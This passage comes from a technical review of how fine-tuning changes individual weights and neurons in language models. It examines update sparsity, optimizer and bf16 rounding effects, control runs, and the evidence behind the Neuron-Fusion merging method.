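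Much of that agreement is automatic, since neither run changed the unmarked weights. If these runs were as sparse as the public Tulu and PRIME models, about 68 percent of the trainable weights matched at the stricter cutoff with DPO and 59 percent with PRIME. Choosing the weights also required a completed training run. The experiment shows that the remaining weights didn't need to change, but it had no comparison with a random subset of the same size, so a different subset might have worked equally well.

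### Supervised and reinforcement-tuned models compared

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured update sparsity in Qwen models of two sizes, using the same cutoff of 0.00001. The reinforcement learning methods it compared (GRPO, DRPO and GPG) differ in how they turn rewards into weight updates.

| Tuned model | Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-1.5B | Supervised, mixed data | 2.8% |
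| lul-SFT | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised, math | 12.06% |
| MiniMath | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised, math | 60.39% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, code | 70.30% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, math | 77.36% |
| RLinf-math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, math | 70.90% |
| E1-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, math | 75.74% |
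| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised, math | 2.3% |
| Aryabhata-1.0 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised, math | 3.2% |
| Satori-SFT-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised, math | 21.84% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, math | 85.70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DRPO, math | 76.70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPG, math | 46.53% |

Models tuned with reinforcement learning generally have more unchanged weights than models tuned with supervised training, but the two groups overlap. Supervised training left 60.39 percent of MiniMath's weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left only 46.53 percent of the GPG model's weights unchanged. The type of training is therefore not enough to predict how many weights will change.

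Wu and colleagues also compared the directions of the updates in two pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning for math. Within each pair, the updates were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to zero) in nearly every layer. This is compatible with the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because two updates can change the same weights in different directions. For example, the updates (0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, −0.01) change the same two weights but have a cosine similarity of zero. A change score ignores signs, so it would be the same for both. Orthogonal updates can therefore give the same ranking of neurons, and the cosine result alone doesn't show that the two models changed in different places.

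An increase in the number of changed weights doesn't necessarily mean the skill has improved. Wu and colleagues found that in models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, the share of changed weights rose gradually during reinforcement learning, while accuracy went up and down.

### Sparse weights and concentrated neurons

A sparse update can still be spread evenly across neurons. Take the gate matrix of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 14,336 rows of 4,096 weights, and suppose that training changes 20 percent of its weights. In one case, the changed weights are scattered at random. Each row then has about 819 of them, and nearly all rows have between 740 and 900. In the other case, training changes every weight in 20 percent of the rows and none elsewhere. With Gaussian changes of the same average size, the two cases compare as follows:

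| | Scattered weights | Whole rows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 80% | 80% |
| Neurons with a changed gate row | 14,336 | 2,867 |
| Share of change in the top 1% of neurons | about 1.1% | about 5% |
| Share of change in the top 20% of neurons | about 21% | 100% |

Both updates are equally sparse, but only the second is concentrated in a subset of neurons. Copying the 20 percent of neurons that changed most into the base model would transfer all of the second update but only about a fifth of the first.

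The published results are closer to the scattered case in at least one respect. In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined by layer, nearly all weight matrices had a similar share of changed weights, except the normalization layers, which hardly changed. An even spread across matrices doesn't guarantee an even spread across the rows within each one, but the rank of the updates also suggests that the changes are scattered. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions it contains, and it averaged between 99.2 and 99.8 percent of the maximum in the four models they tested.

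A very sparse update can still have high rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 update that changes only the diagonal has full rank, although it leaves 99.98 percent of the weights unchanged. But the rank can't exceed the number of rows with at least one changed weight. In the example with whole rows, the rank could be at most 2,867, or 70 percent of the maximum. If an update to a square query matrix has a rank above 99 percent of the maximum, it must change at least one weight in more than 99 percent of the rows. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning left most attention neurons in these models unchanged. It could still have changed some of them far more than others, because a row counts even if only one of its weights changed.

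### Which parts of the network change most?

The share of weights that changed in a matrix doesn't show how large the changes were. Sun and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models and found larger average relative changes in feed-forward layers than in attention layers, with the largest in the gate matrices. Using relative averages matters because feed-forward layers have many more weights. If every attention and feed-forward weight in Llama 3.1 8B changed by the same amount, the feed-forward layers would hold about 81 percent of the total change.

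Sun and colleagues say the larger changes fit their other evidence that instruction tuning stores the behavior mainly in feed-forward neurons. They note that the comparison does not itself test causation.

Some of the change can also occur outside these layers. Wu and colleagues found that supervised training substantially changed the output head, the final vocabulary matrix, while reinforcement learning changed it much less. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) describe an extreme case. They trained Qwen3-32B with LoRA to plan lessons. For each of five activities in a lesson, the model had to choose among teaching options and describe its choices. The training answers always used the options that scored highest on a measure of how well teaching suits the learner, and their descriptions came from a bank of 100 phrases.

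The output projection, the paper's name for the same matrix, held 75 to 93 percent of the update's energy (the sum of the squared weight changes), depending on the LoRA rank. After adjusting for size, the change there was 18 to 30 times larger than in any of the model's 64 layers, and the remaining energy was spread almost evenly across those layers. The model had largely memorized its training phrases. In one test, it copied 748 of 750 descriptions word for word. It also repeated the same options across all five activities in every case, including 200 cases it had not seen in training. In the 30 cases that educators rated, the model's score on the measure rose from +0.05 to +0.42, while the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5.

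Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that fine-tuning changed the model's readout and left its underlying computation largely unchanged. The copied phrases are consistent with this conclusion, but the researchers did not test it by restoring the original vocabulary matrix. They also trained four versions on more varied answers. The vocabulary matrix held 66 to 80 percent of the energy in three of these and 41 percent in the fourth. They attribute the lower figure to training answers that a simple change to the readout couldn't reproduce. That version also had the fewest training examples, 52 compared with 150 to 300 for the others, which may explain part of the difference. They trained each version only once.

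The 75 to 93 percent range also depends on squaring the changes. Suppose the vocabulary matrix contains 2.5 percent of the weights, roughly its share in a model of this size, and each of its weights changes 20 times as much as a weight elsewhere. The matrix would then account for 91 percent of the squared change but only 34 percent of the absolute change, which C(i) measures. In either case, a ranking limited to feed-forward and attention neurons would still produce a list of "most-changed" neurons while leaving out the matrix whose weights changed most.

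## What makes a weight move besides a new skill?

A change score measures the net change in a neuron's weights after hundreds or thousands of small training steps. Each step depends on the gradient, the optimizer and the number format, as well as on what the model is learning. The first three can give a neuron a high score even if it has little to do with the new skill, or hide a change that matters.

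### The gradient of a neuron's input weights

Training starts from the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. For a gated neuron, let rₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream just after the layer, at token t. The neuron adds its activation times dᵢ to the stream, so the loss responds to the activation with strength rₜ · dᵢ. The chain rule then gives an error signal for the gate product:

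eᵢₜ = (rₜ · dᵢ) × (uᵢ · xₜ) × Swish′(gᵢ · xₜ)

Here Swish′ is the slope of Swish. As noted earlier, one token's gradient for the gate row is this signal times the input vector. Over all the tokens in a batch, the total is

∂L/∂gᵢ = Σₜ eᵢₜ xₜ

The up row's gradient has the same form, except that Swish(gᵢ · xₜ) replaces the last two factors of the error signal. The down column's gradient is the sum over t of the neuron's activation times rₜ.

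All three gradients are close to zero on tokens where the neuron is off. The slope of Swish is about 1.09 at a gate product of 2 but only −0.002 at −8. A neuron that is active on half of all tokens therefore gets contributions from 500 times as many tokens as one active on one token in a thousand. Whatever the task, the more active neuron's gradient is about 500 times as large if the contributions all have the same sign, and about 22 times as large if the signs are random.

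A weight also gets a larger gradient when the input entry it multiplies is large. If one coordinate of the input x is usually around 10 and another around 1, the weight on the first gets roughly ten times the gradient. All neurons in a layer receive the same x, so a large coordinate enlarges the gradient of the corresponding weight in every neuron. It affects particular neurons more only if they tend to be active on the tokens where that coordinate is large.

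### Plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a small number, the learning rate η, from the weight. The weight's net movement is then proportional to the sum of its gradients, so a change score reflects all the differences in gradient size just described.

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* tested whether large weight changes under plain gradient descent can be traced to particular training text. The researchers trained a three-layer model with 12.2 million weights from scratch and recorded every step. They found no discernible relationship between the weight changes and the text for whole batches of 20 examples. When they split each batch's gradient into the contributions of single examples, they could connect some unusually large changes to specific words. Text containing "war", for example, produced sharp changes in one unit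 in the last layer. The researchers then looked at the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" with this unit, without it, or both. Removing the unit changed the prediction in 56 percent of these cases, usually to "war".

The method mostly failed in the first layer. Removing one unit there changed predictions involving 330 different tokens, and the method had flagged only 8 of them. The labels also suggest that the "war" unit is a row of the layer's second matrix, which would make it one coordinate of the layer's output instead of a feed-forward neuron. The results show that a large movement can carry information about the training data, but the researchers needed the movements from single examples to find it, whereas the weight difference Δ adds up the movements from all the batches.

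### How Adam removes the gradient's size

Developers nearly always train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running mean m of the gradient G and a running mean v of its square, and uses their ratio to set the step:

1. m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)G
2. v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)G²
3. w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly old gradients lose their influence on the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero.) If the gradient is always 0.001, then m and √v are both 0.001, so the weight moves by η. The weight also moves by η if the gradient is always 0.000001, because the ratio m/√v is still 1.

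If the gradient has a constant size but a random sign, m is mostly smaller than √v and the steps partly cancel. The sum of the running means is close to the sum of the gradients themselves, so after n steps the weight is typically about η√n from where it started. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the typical net movement over 1,000 steps is:

| Gradient | Adam | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
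| Size 0.001, constant sign | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Size 0.000001, constant sign | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |
| Size 0.001, random sign | 0.0003 | 0.0000003 |
| Size 0.000001, random sign | 0.0003 | 0.0000000003 |

(In practice, plain gradient descent uses a much higher learning rate, which scales up every value in the last column.) Under Adam, net movement depends mainly on how consistently the gradient keeps its sign. For example, a gradient that is positive in 55 percent of the steps and negative in 45 percent moves the weight by about 0.001, three times the typical random drift.

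The change score shows the same effect. After these 1,000 steps, a gate row of 4,096 weights would have an L1 score of about 1 if the signs of their gradients were random, about 5 if a tenth of the weights had gradients with a constant sign, and 41 if all of them did.

With Adam, a single large gradient can't move a weight very far. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that one Adam step is at most 10 times the learning rate η with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and about 1.4η with β₂ = 0.95, a common setting for large language models. With the first setting, even a contrived sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large ones produced a step of only 6.57η. The gradient's size matters again if it is far below ε (usually 10⁻⁸), because ε then dominates the denominator of Adam's update.

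Adam also weakens the advantage of often-active neurons without removing it. Suppose a neuron's weight gets a gradient in only 1 percent of steps, always with the same sign and size. Then √v settles at about a tenth of that size, so each gradient moves the weight by about 10η in total. Over a long run, the weight moves about a tenth as far as one that gets the same gradient at every step, compared with a hundredth as far under plain gradient descent.

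Many things besides a new skill can keep a gradient's sign constant. If every training answer starts with the same phrase, uses short sentences or puts the result in a box, every batch pushes some weights in the same direction. Learning a skill may also move the weights very little. If the model learns something in 50 steps and the gradient's sign is random after that, the consistent movement is only 0.0005, not much more than the 0.0003 of random drift over the whole run. By contrast, something the model never fully learns can keep pushing the same weights until training ends.

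### Weight decay and the length of training

AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step by η times a constant λ times the weight. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.00001, 1,000 steps shrink a weight by 0.1 percent. For a feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose 12,288 weights average 0.01 in absolute value, the shrinkage adds up to about 0.12, compared with about 3.1 from random drift, so weight decay has little influence in a short fine-tuning run. It changes neurons with large weights more, but it does not affect cosine similarity if it shrinks the whole row equally.

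Longer training increases scores through both consistent movement, which grows in proportion to the number of steps, and random drift, which grows with the square root of that number. The ratio of consistent movement to drift is therefore ten times higher after 10,000 steps than after 100. Scores from runs with different lengths or learning rates aren't directly comparable, even for the same base model and data. The growth can slow down. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of changed weights rose gradually and then leveled off at around 20 percent.

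### Rounding in bfloat16

A calculated change to a weight shows up in Δ only if the number format can represent it. Bfloat16 (bf16) has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. The gap between values doubles at every power of two, so larger weights need larger changes before their stored values move.

| Weight near | Gap between neighboring values | Steps of 0.00001 needed to change the stored value |
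|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 49 |

The last column assumes that small updates accumulate, but pure bf16 training doesn't keep track of updates that are lost to rounding. Adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 and rounding to the nearest bf16 value gives the original weight. After 1,000 such steps, the weight is still 0.02, although Adam's updates add up to 0.01. A weight of 0.002 that the updates push upward does move, but only until it reaches about 0.0039, where the gap between bf16 values doubles and rounding starts to erase the updates. Weight decay has no effect at these settings because it shrinks a weight by one part in a million, which is far too little for bf16 to record.

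Most developers avoid this with mixed-precision training, in which the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight and rounds it to bf16 for each pass through the model. Small updates add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, the weight of 0.02 is stored as roughly 0.03. Random drift of 0.0003 would usually be visible in this weight, because it is more than twice the gap between adjacent bf16 values. For a weight of 0.2, the same drift is less than half a gap, so the two bf16 checkpoints would usually match.

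This filter can hide random drift in large weights while letting consistent movement through, which makes it more plausible that big changes reflect learning. In small weights it lets both through, so a neuron with many small weights can have more visible changes than its neighbors after the same updates.

Two studies from 2026 measured how much of the weights' movement is hidden by rounding during reinforcement learning. Both were done to find ways to send less data between computers that train a model together.

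Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on math problems, at a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99 percent kept the same bf16 value. At that learning rate, a typical update can change a bf16 value in one step only if the weight is below roughly 0.0008, and 94.8 to 97.6 percent of the weights in each model are larger than that. During the first 20 steps, while the learning rate rose from zero to its full value, the share of weights whose bf16 value changed rose with it and then fell back, which fits the rounding explanation well.

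*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared number formats in a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. In a GRPO run, 99.46 percent of the 32-bit master weights changed per step, but only 0.61 percent changed when rounded to bf16. The share was 2.43 percent in FP16, a 16-bit format with smaller gaps between values than bf16, and 0.066 percent in FP8, a coarser 8-bit format.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that 72 percent of the weights in the PRIME run "never received an update" by counting changes in stored values. With gradients as dense as those in the 2026 experiments, most of those weights probably did receive updates, but the updates were too small to change the stored values. Learning rates may also explain part of the difference between sparse reinforcement learning and dense supervised training, since reinforcement learning usually needs lower ones to remain stable.

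### Where reinforcement learning changes weights

Rounding depends on the size of a weight, which the base model largely fixes before fine-tuning starts. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that the base model determines much more than this. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates:

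1. Each update keeps the model's output probabilities close to what they were before, which limits the size of the step.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights directs the step away from the matrix's principal directions, the ones with the largest effect on its output.
3. Bf16 rounding hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

They think the second part is the underlying cause of where changes appear, and that precision amplifies the visible sparsity but doesn't create the bias behind it. To show that rounding contributes, they raised the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Unlike earlier studies, they count a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value is identical. By that count, 53.8 percent of the weights in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview are unchanged, whereas Wu and colleagues reported 77.36 percent for the same model using a fixed cutoff of 0.00001.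 A fixed cutoff can miss changes in very small weights, but that alone may not explain such a large difference, because the gap between neighboring bf16 values is below the cutoff only for weights under about 0.002.

The evidence for a shared location comes from five models that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight base model and went through reinforcement learning with different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one layer, an average of 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. If the runs changed similar numbers of weights, about 73 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in another, compared with 60 percent by chance. Zhu and colleagues describe the runs as using disjoint data, but the runs are probably less independent than that suggests, because two of the five models are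 successive versions of one model and both trained on a mixture that includes math and code.

The changes also formed bands, which matter more for neurons than the overlap does. Certain rows of the query, key and value matrices changed in most of the five runs, as did certain columns of the output matrix. An attention neuron is made up of such rows and columns. In a separate analysis of one training run, the most-changed rows and columns were already visible after 240 steps and were the same at 720 and 1,200. So an attention neuron can rank high for weight change because of the base model, whatever the fine-tuning data.

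It is harder to say whether the overlap comes from the structure that Zhu and colleagues propose or simply from the sizes of the weights. Suppose half the weights in a matrix are small and each has a 90 percent chance of changing visibly in any run, while the other half are large and each has a 30 percent chance. Each run then changes 60 percent of the weights, and 75 percent of those also change in another run. These numbers are invented, but they give almost the same overlap as the real models without any preference for particular directions. Comparing the overlap only among weights of similar size would help separate the two explanations.

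Zhu and colleagues compared the changes with principal weights, which they define as the largest entries in a version of the matrix that keeps only its strongest directions. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. When they excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap between changed and principal weights fell further. Their explanation predicts this drop, but so does rounding, because the remaining principal weights are larger and need larger updates before the stored value changes.

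In their most direct test, Zhu and colleagues altered the base model without changing what it computes. They mixed the value rows within each head and undid the mixing in the output matrix. Because this mixing is always possible, the attention neuron is a unit only by convention. In one layer, they also reordered the heads. After reinforcement learning, the overlap between the locations of the weight changes in this model and in an unaltered run dropped to chance in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure is the source of the bias. The test shows that the location of the changes depends on how the base model's weights are arranged. But mixing rows also changes the size of individual weights, and reordering heads moves every weight to a new position, so a bias due to weight size would also explain the drop.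 Either way, the result is a problem for change scores, because two models that compute the same function had their visible changes in different places.

A training experiment gives the structural explanation some independent support. Zhu and colleagues used the base model to choose which weights to train and froze the rest. The average score on four math benchmarks after 320 steps was:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Average score |
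|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 |

Training only the principal weights worked worst, even compared with training an equal number of other weights. But a random selection scored within a point of the chosen selection of the same size, though the gap was somewhat larger after 500 steps (58.4 against 56.9). This suggests that a good score from training only some of the weights is weak evidence that those particular weights were needed. Mukherjee and colleagues had no random comparison when they retrained only the weights that had changed.

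The 2026 measurements support Zhu and colleagues' finding that the underlying updates are dense and that rounding makes them look sparse, but they differ in how much remains to be explained by structure. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate from weight sizes and the learning rate alone that 95 to 98 percent of weights stay unchanged after one step. Their estimate doesn't cover a whole training run, in which small updates have time to accumulate, and it doesn't explain the bands. Hu and colleagues adopt the three-part explanation. They also found that by the tenth step, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed had changed before, although at most about 6 percent of all weights could have changed by then. They interpret this as evidence of a persistent set of frequently updated weights, but small weights would produce the same pattern because they cross rounding boundaries easily.

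### Control runs

To find which neurons moved because of a skill, one can fine-tune the same base model again, changing one thing at a time. The learning rate, number of steps and number format should stay the same, since they all affect the score.

Repeating the training with a second random seed shows how much of a ranking is due to chance. In the two-seed test described earlier, the overlap was about 60.5 percent. This control can't separate the skill from anything else both runs share, such as the style of the answers or the sizes of the base model's weights.

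Training the same base model on an unrelated dataset shows which weights change without the new skill. Mukherjee and colleagues came close to this by training the same model on general preference data and then on answers to math problems, using direct preference optimization both times. Of the weights that changed with the math data, 67.1 percent had also changed with the general data, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance. That overlap is larger than the one between two seeds on the same data. The comparison isn't quite even, because the math run changed only 14.6 percent of the weights, and these may be the ones that move most easily in any run. Still, the result gives little reason to think that the location of a change identifies the data that caused it. The direction may be more informative, since Wu and colleagues found that updates from different reinforcement learning runs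 were nearly orthogonal.

These studies counted single weights, but the same control works for neurons. Suppose one neuron scores 0.9 after visual tuning and 0.8 after equally long training on unrelated text, while another scores 0.5 and 0.1. The first ranks higher in the visual run, but the second neuron's change is more specific to visual tuning. A neuron that scores high in both runs may still be involved in the visual skill, because two skills can use the same neuron.

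Shuffling the labels is a stricter control. The researcher keeps all the questions and answers but pairs them at random, so the model trains on the same words, formats and answer lengths but can't learn how to answer. Neurons that score equally high in this run probably respond to those surface features. But the model may memorize the random pairs, which could require larger weight changes than learning a rule would. The researcher should therefore check how well it reproduces the shuffled answers, and stop training early if it has begun to memorize them. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to assign rewards at random. *The Path Not Taken* varies the data, the algorithm and the base model's weights, but doesn't test shuffled labels or random rewards.

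## Does keeping or training only the most-changed neurons preserve the skill?

Researchers can directly test whether the most-changed neurons hold a new skill in two ways. They can copy only those neurons' weight differences into the base model and check whether it gains the skill, or they can train only those neurons, starting from the base model. Yu and Ananiadou built a version of the first test into Neuron-Fusion, a method for merging a base model with its tuned version. Xu and colleagues used the second in neuron-level fine-tuning (NeFT). Both studies report good results, but neither repeated the test with randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to tell how much selecting the most-changed neurons contributed.

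### How Neuron-Fusion works

Neuron-Fusion needs the weights of both models but no further training. It has three steps:

1. Compute the change score C(i) of every neuron and mark the M percent with the highest scores.
2. In each weight matrix, keep K percent of the entries of Δ and set the rest to zero.
3. Restore the changes of the marked neurons, then add the resulting Δ to the base weights.

The last step has two versions. Replacement restores every entry of Δ that belongs to a marked neuron. Rescaling leaves the deleted entries at zero and multiplies the surviving ones by C(i) / C′(i), where C′(i) is the neuron's score after the deletions.

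For example, suppose the change to a neuron's input weights is (0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01), which gives a score of 0.10. Keeping the two largest entries leaves a score of 0.08, so the factor is 0.10 / 0.08 = 1.25 and the rescaled change is (0.0625, 0.0375, 0, 0). The shift in the neuron's product with an input x is then:

| Input x | Full change | After deletion | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
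| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling gives the right answer for the uniform input. It overshoots by 25 percent when the input is nonzero only at the surviving entries, and it restores nothing when the input is nonzero only at the deleted ones. As an earlier example showed, it can also reverse the effect if the changes have mixed signs. Replacement avoids these errors because it copies the tuned weights exactly.

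Both versions keep some of the changes in the unmarked neurons, so neither transfers only the changes in the most-changed neurons. With K at 20 percent and M at 30 percent, replacement would copy about 44 percent of all weight differences if the surviving entries were evenly spread, with 30 points coming from the marked neurons and 14 from the unmarked ones. If the merged model can still answer questions about images, the changes in the unmarked neurons might be part of the reason.

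### The rival merging methods

All the methods that Yu and Ananiadou compared add an altered version of Δ to the base weights. They alter it in different ways:

- Task arithmetic multiplies every entry by the same constant, α.
- TIES keeps the largest entries and deletes the rest. It also resolves conflicts in sign between several tuned models, but with only one tuned model there are no conflicts.
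- Breadcrumbs deletes the very largest entries as well as the smallest.
- DARE deletes entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.
- DELLA also deletes at random and enlarges the rest, but it is more likely to delete small entries.

Neuron-Fusion can use any of the first three methods for its second step. Task arithmetic deletes nothing, so when it is combined with replacement, the marked neurons presumably keep their full change and every other neuron keeps α times its change. This is the simplest form of the idea because the two groups differ only in how much of their change they keep.

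### The scores

The tests used the Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models described earlier, each with its vision-tuned version. The seven language benchmarks covered reading comprehension, common sense, school science and mathematics. The six visual benchmarks included ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and GQA, which tests reasoning about pictures. The overall score is the mean of the language average and the visual average.

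| Model or method | Llama: language | Llama: visual | Llama: overall | Mistral: language | Mistral: visual | Mistral: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 57.14 | 64.76 | 60.95 | 55.40 | 63.07 | 59.23 |
| Base language model put back | 62.91 | 48.63 | 55.77 | 56.89 | 32.53 | 44.71 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.39 | 63.90 | 62.65 | 56.86 | 63.16 | 60.01 |
| TIES | 62.43 | 62.19 | 62.31 | 57.60 | 62.57 | 60.08 |
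| Breadcrumbs | 60.20 | 64.60 | 62.40 | 57.46 | 62.53 | 59.99 |
| DARE | 56.91 | 64.93 | 60.92 | 55.74 | 63.13 | 59.43 |
| DELLA | 55.60 | 64.12 | 59.86 | 53.63 | 62.27 | 57.95 |
| Task arithmetic + replacement | 61.89 | 63.90 | 62.90 | 57.80 | 62.73 | 60.27 |
| TIES + replacement | 61.80 | 63.27 | 62.54 | 57.34 | 62.43 | 59.89 |
| TIES + rescaling | 61.2 | 63.5 | 62.35 | 56.85 | 62.67 | 59.76 |
| Breadcrumbs + replacement | 62.00 | 63.53 | 62.77 | 57.09 | 63.07 | 60.08 |
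| Breadcrumbs + rescaling | 61.74 | 63.40 | 62.57 | 57.31 | 61.86 | 59.59 |

Task arithmetic with replacement has the highest overall score on both models. It beats the best method without marked neurons by 0.25 points on Llama (62.90 against 62.65) and by 0.19 on Mistral (60.27 against 60.08).

These margins are small enough to be chance. Every score in the detailed results is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that each benchmark used 500 questions. If two merged models differed in correctness on only 5 percent of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their overall scores would be about 0.28 points. The same combination came first on both models, which counts slightly in its favor but doesn't establish that it is better.

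Comparing each combination with the method it builds on is a fairer test of the marked neurons. On Llama, adding the restoration step raised the overall score in all five cases, by 0.04 to 0.37 points. On Mistral, it raised the score in two cases and lowered it in three. TIES fell from 60.08 to 59.89 with replacement and to 59.76 with rescaling, and Breadcrumbs fell from 59.99 to 59.59 with rescaling.

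If the most-changed neurons hold the visual skill, restoring their changes should mainly improve the visual score. It did so in four of the ten comparisons, made no difference in one, and coincided with a lower visual score in five. With TIES on Llama, the visual score rose as expected, by 1.08 points with replacement and 1.31 with rescaling, while the language score fell by 0.63 and 1.23. With Breadcrumbs on Llama, replacement instead raised the language score by 1.80 points and lowered the visual score by 1.07.

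That is odd, because restoring tuned weights should make the merged model more like the tuned one, which is better at vision and worse at language. The two runs probably used different values of K, so the combined method deleted more of Δ before restoring the marked neurons. If so, the comparison reflects both changes, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

Little of the benefit depends on choosing neurons. On Llama, plain task arithmetic recovers 74 percent of the language score lost in visual tuning and keeps 95 percent of the visual gain. Adding replacement raises the language recovery to 82 percent and still keeps 95 percent of the visual gain. Task arithmetic shrinks large and small changes by the same proportion, so its success is not evidence that small changes in particular damage language.

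Breadcrumbs removes the largest individual weight changes, yet its visual score on Llama is 64.60, almost the same as the tuned model's 64.76. If the visual skill depended on those few changes, the score should have dropped. This is weaker evidence about neurons, since a neuron can have a high change score because of many moderate changes that Breadcrumbs keeps. DARE, which picks weights at random, also preserves the visual score.

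On Mistral, the best merged model has a higher language score than the base model (57.80 against 56.89) because of one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, on which visual tuning had raised the score from 66.4 to 73.6. Without CommonsenseQA, the merged model averages 55.1 and the base model 55.3.

### How many neurons does it restore?

To test how the number of restored neurons affects the scores, Yu and Ananiadou fixed K at 0.2, used TIES with rescaling, and varied M from 0.0 to 0.5. The visual score rose sharply up to M = 0.3 and then began to decline, while the language score fell gradually throughout. They take this as evidence that neurons with large changes are more important for the visual skill.

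M = 0.3 most likely means 30 percent of neurons, although the paper writes "M%", which would make it 0.3 percent. The paper also describes M as the fraction of neurons restored, and it writes K with the same percent sign even though the merging software it used takes K as a fraction between 0 and 1. In a network the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 30 percent would be about 137,600 of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons, or 4,301 in each layer. The "small subset of neurons" described in the introduction would then be nearly a third of the feed-forward neurons. If M means 0.3 percent, the subset would be only 43 neurons per layer, a far more striking result.

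Rescaling also makes the experiment harder to interpret. It makes the surviving entries larger than they were in the tuned model, without restoring the deleted ones. If a neuron's weight changes follow a Gaussian distribution, the largest 20 percent account for about 44 percent of its change score, so rescaling multiplies them by about 2.3. The factor is somewhat lower for the most-changed neurons, because they keep more than 20 percent of their entries when the cutoff applies to the whole matrix. Raising M therefore increases the total size of the update, and that alone might improve the visual score, regardless of which neurons the method rescales.

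Results for different values of K make this explanation more plausible. On Llama, all five rival methods had their lowest visual score at K = 0.1, improved as K increased, and then declined again. So restoring more of Δ without selecting neurons makes the visual score rise and fall in much the same way. The language scores of task arithmetic, TIES and Breadcrumbs fell steadily as K increased, as they did when M increased.

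The largest improvement was on ScienceQA. Accuracy was 0 percent with the base language model put back, but keeping 20 percent of the weight differences raised it to 7 percent, and restoring the marked neurons at M = 0.3 raised it to 52.6 percent. The paper doesn't name the model, but the starting point matches Mistral, which scores 0.0 percent on this benchmark with its base weights, while Llama scores 15.2 percent. Plain TIES scores 53.8 percent on ScienceQA with Mistral, presumably at a higher K, so a merged model can reach about the same accuracy without treating the most-changed neurons differently.

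Part of the gain may also have little to do with vision. The paper's four example questions offer two to four choices each, so guessing would get at least a quarter of them right. An accuracy of zero suggests that the model wasn't giving usable answers. It sometimes replied that it couldn't see the image or the choices, and sometimes gave an answer that wasn't among the choices, such as "flamboyant cuttlefish" for a question about a katydid and a sea slug. Two of the four examples, about how to close a letter and how to name a figure of speech, can be answered from the text alone. Restoring Δ may have taught the model to choose from the list, a useful skill that doesn't require understanding pictures.

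Yu and Ananiadou sorted the corrected answers by type of error. In 56.7 percent of the corrections made by the initial 20 percent of weight differences, the model had previously refused to answer. The restoration step produced 97.2 percent of the corrections to answers that had not been grounded in the question. But that step also produced 45.6 of the 52.6 points gained (87 percent), so it would account for most corrections of almost any type.

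### The missing control

Neuron-Fusion would be a much better test of the hypothesis if it had also restored randomly chosen neurons or the least-changed ones. The paper doesn't report doing this, and neither does the conference version that Yu and Ananiadou published in November 2025.

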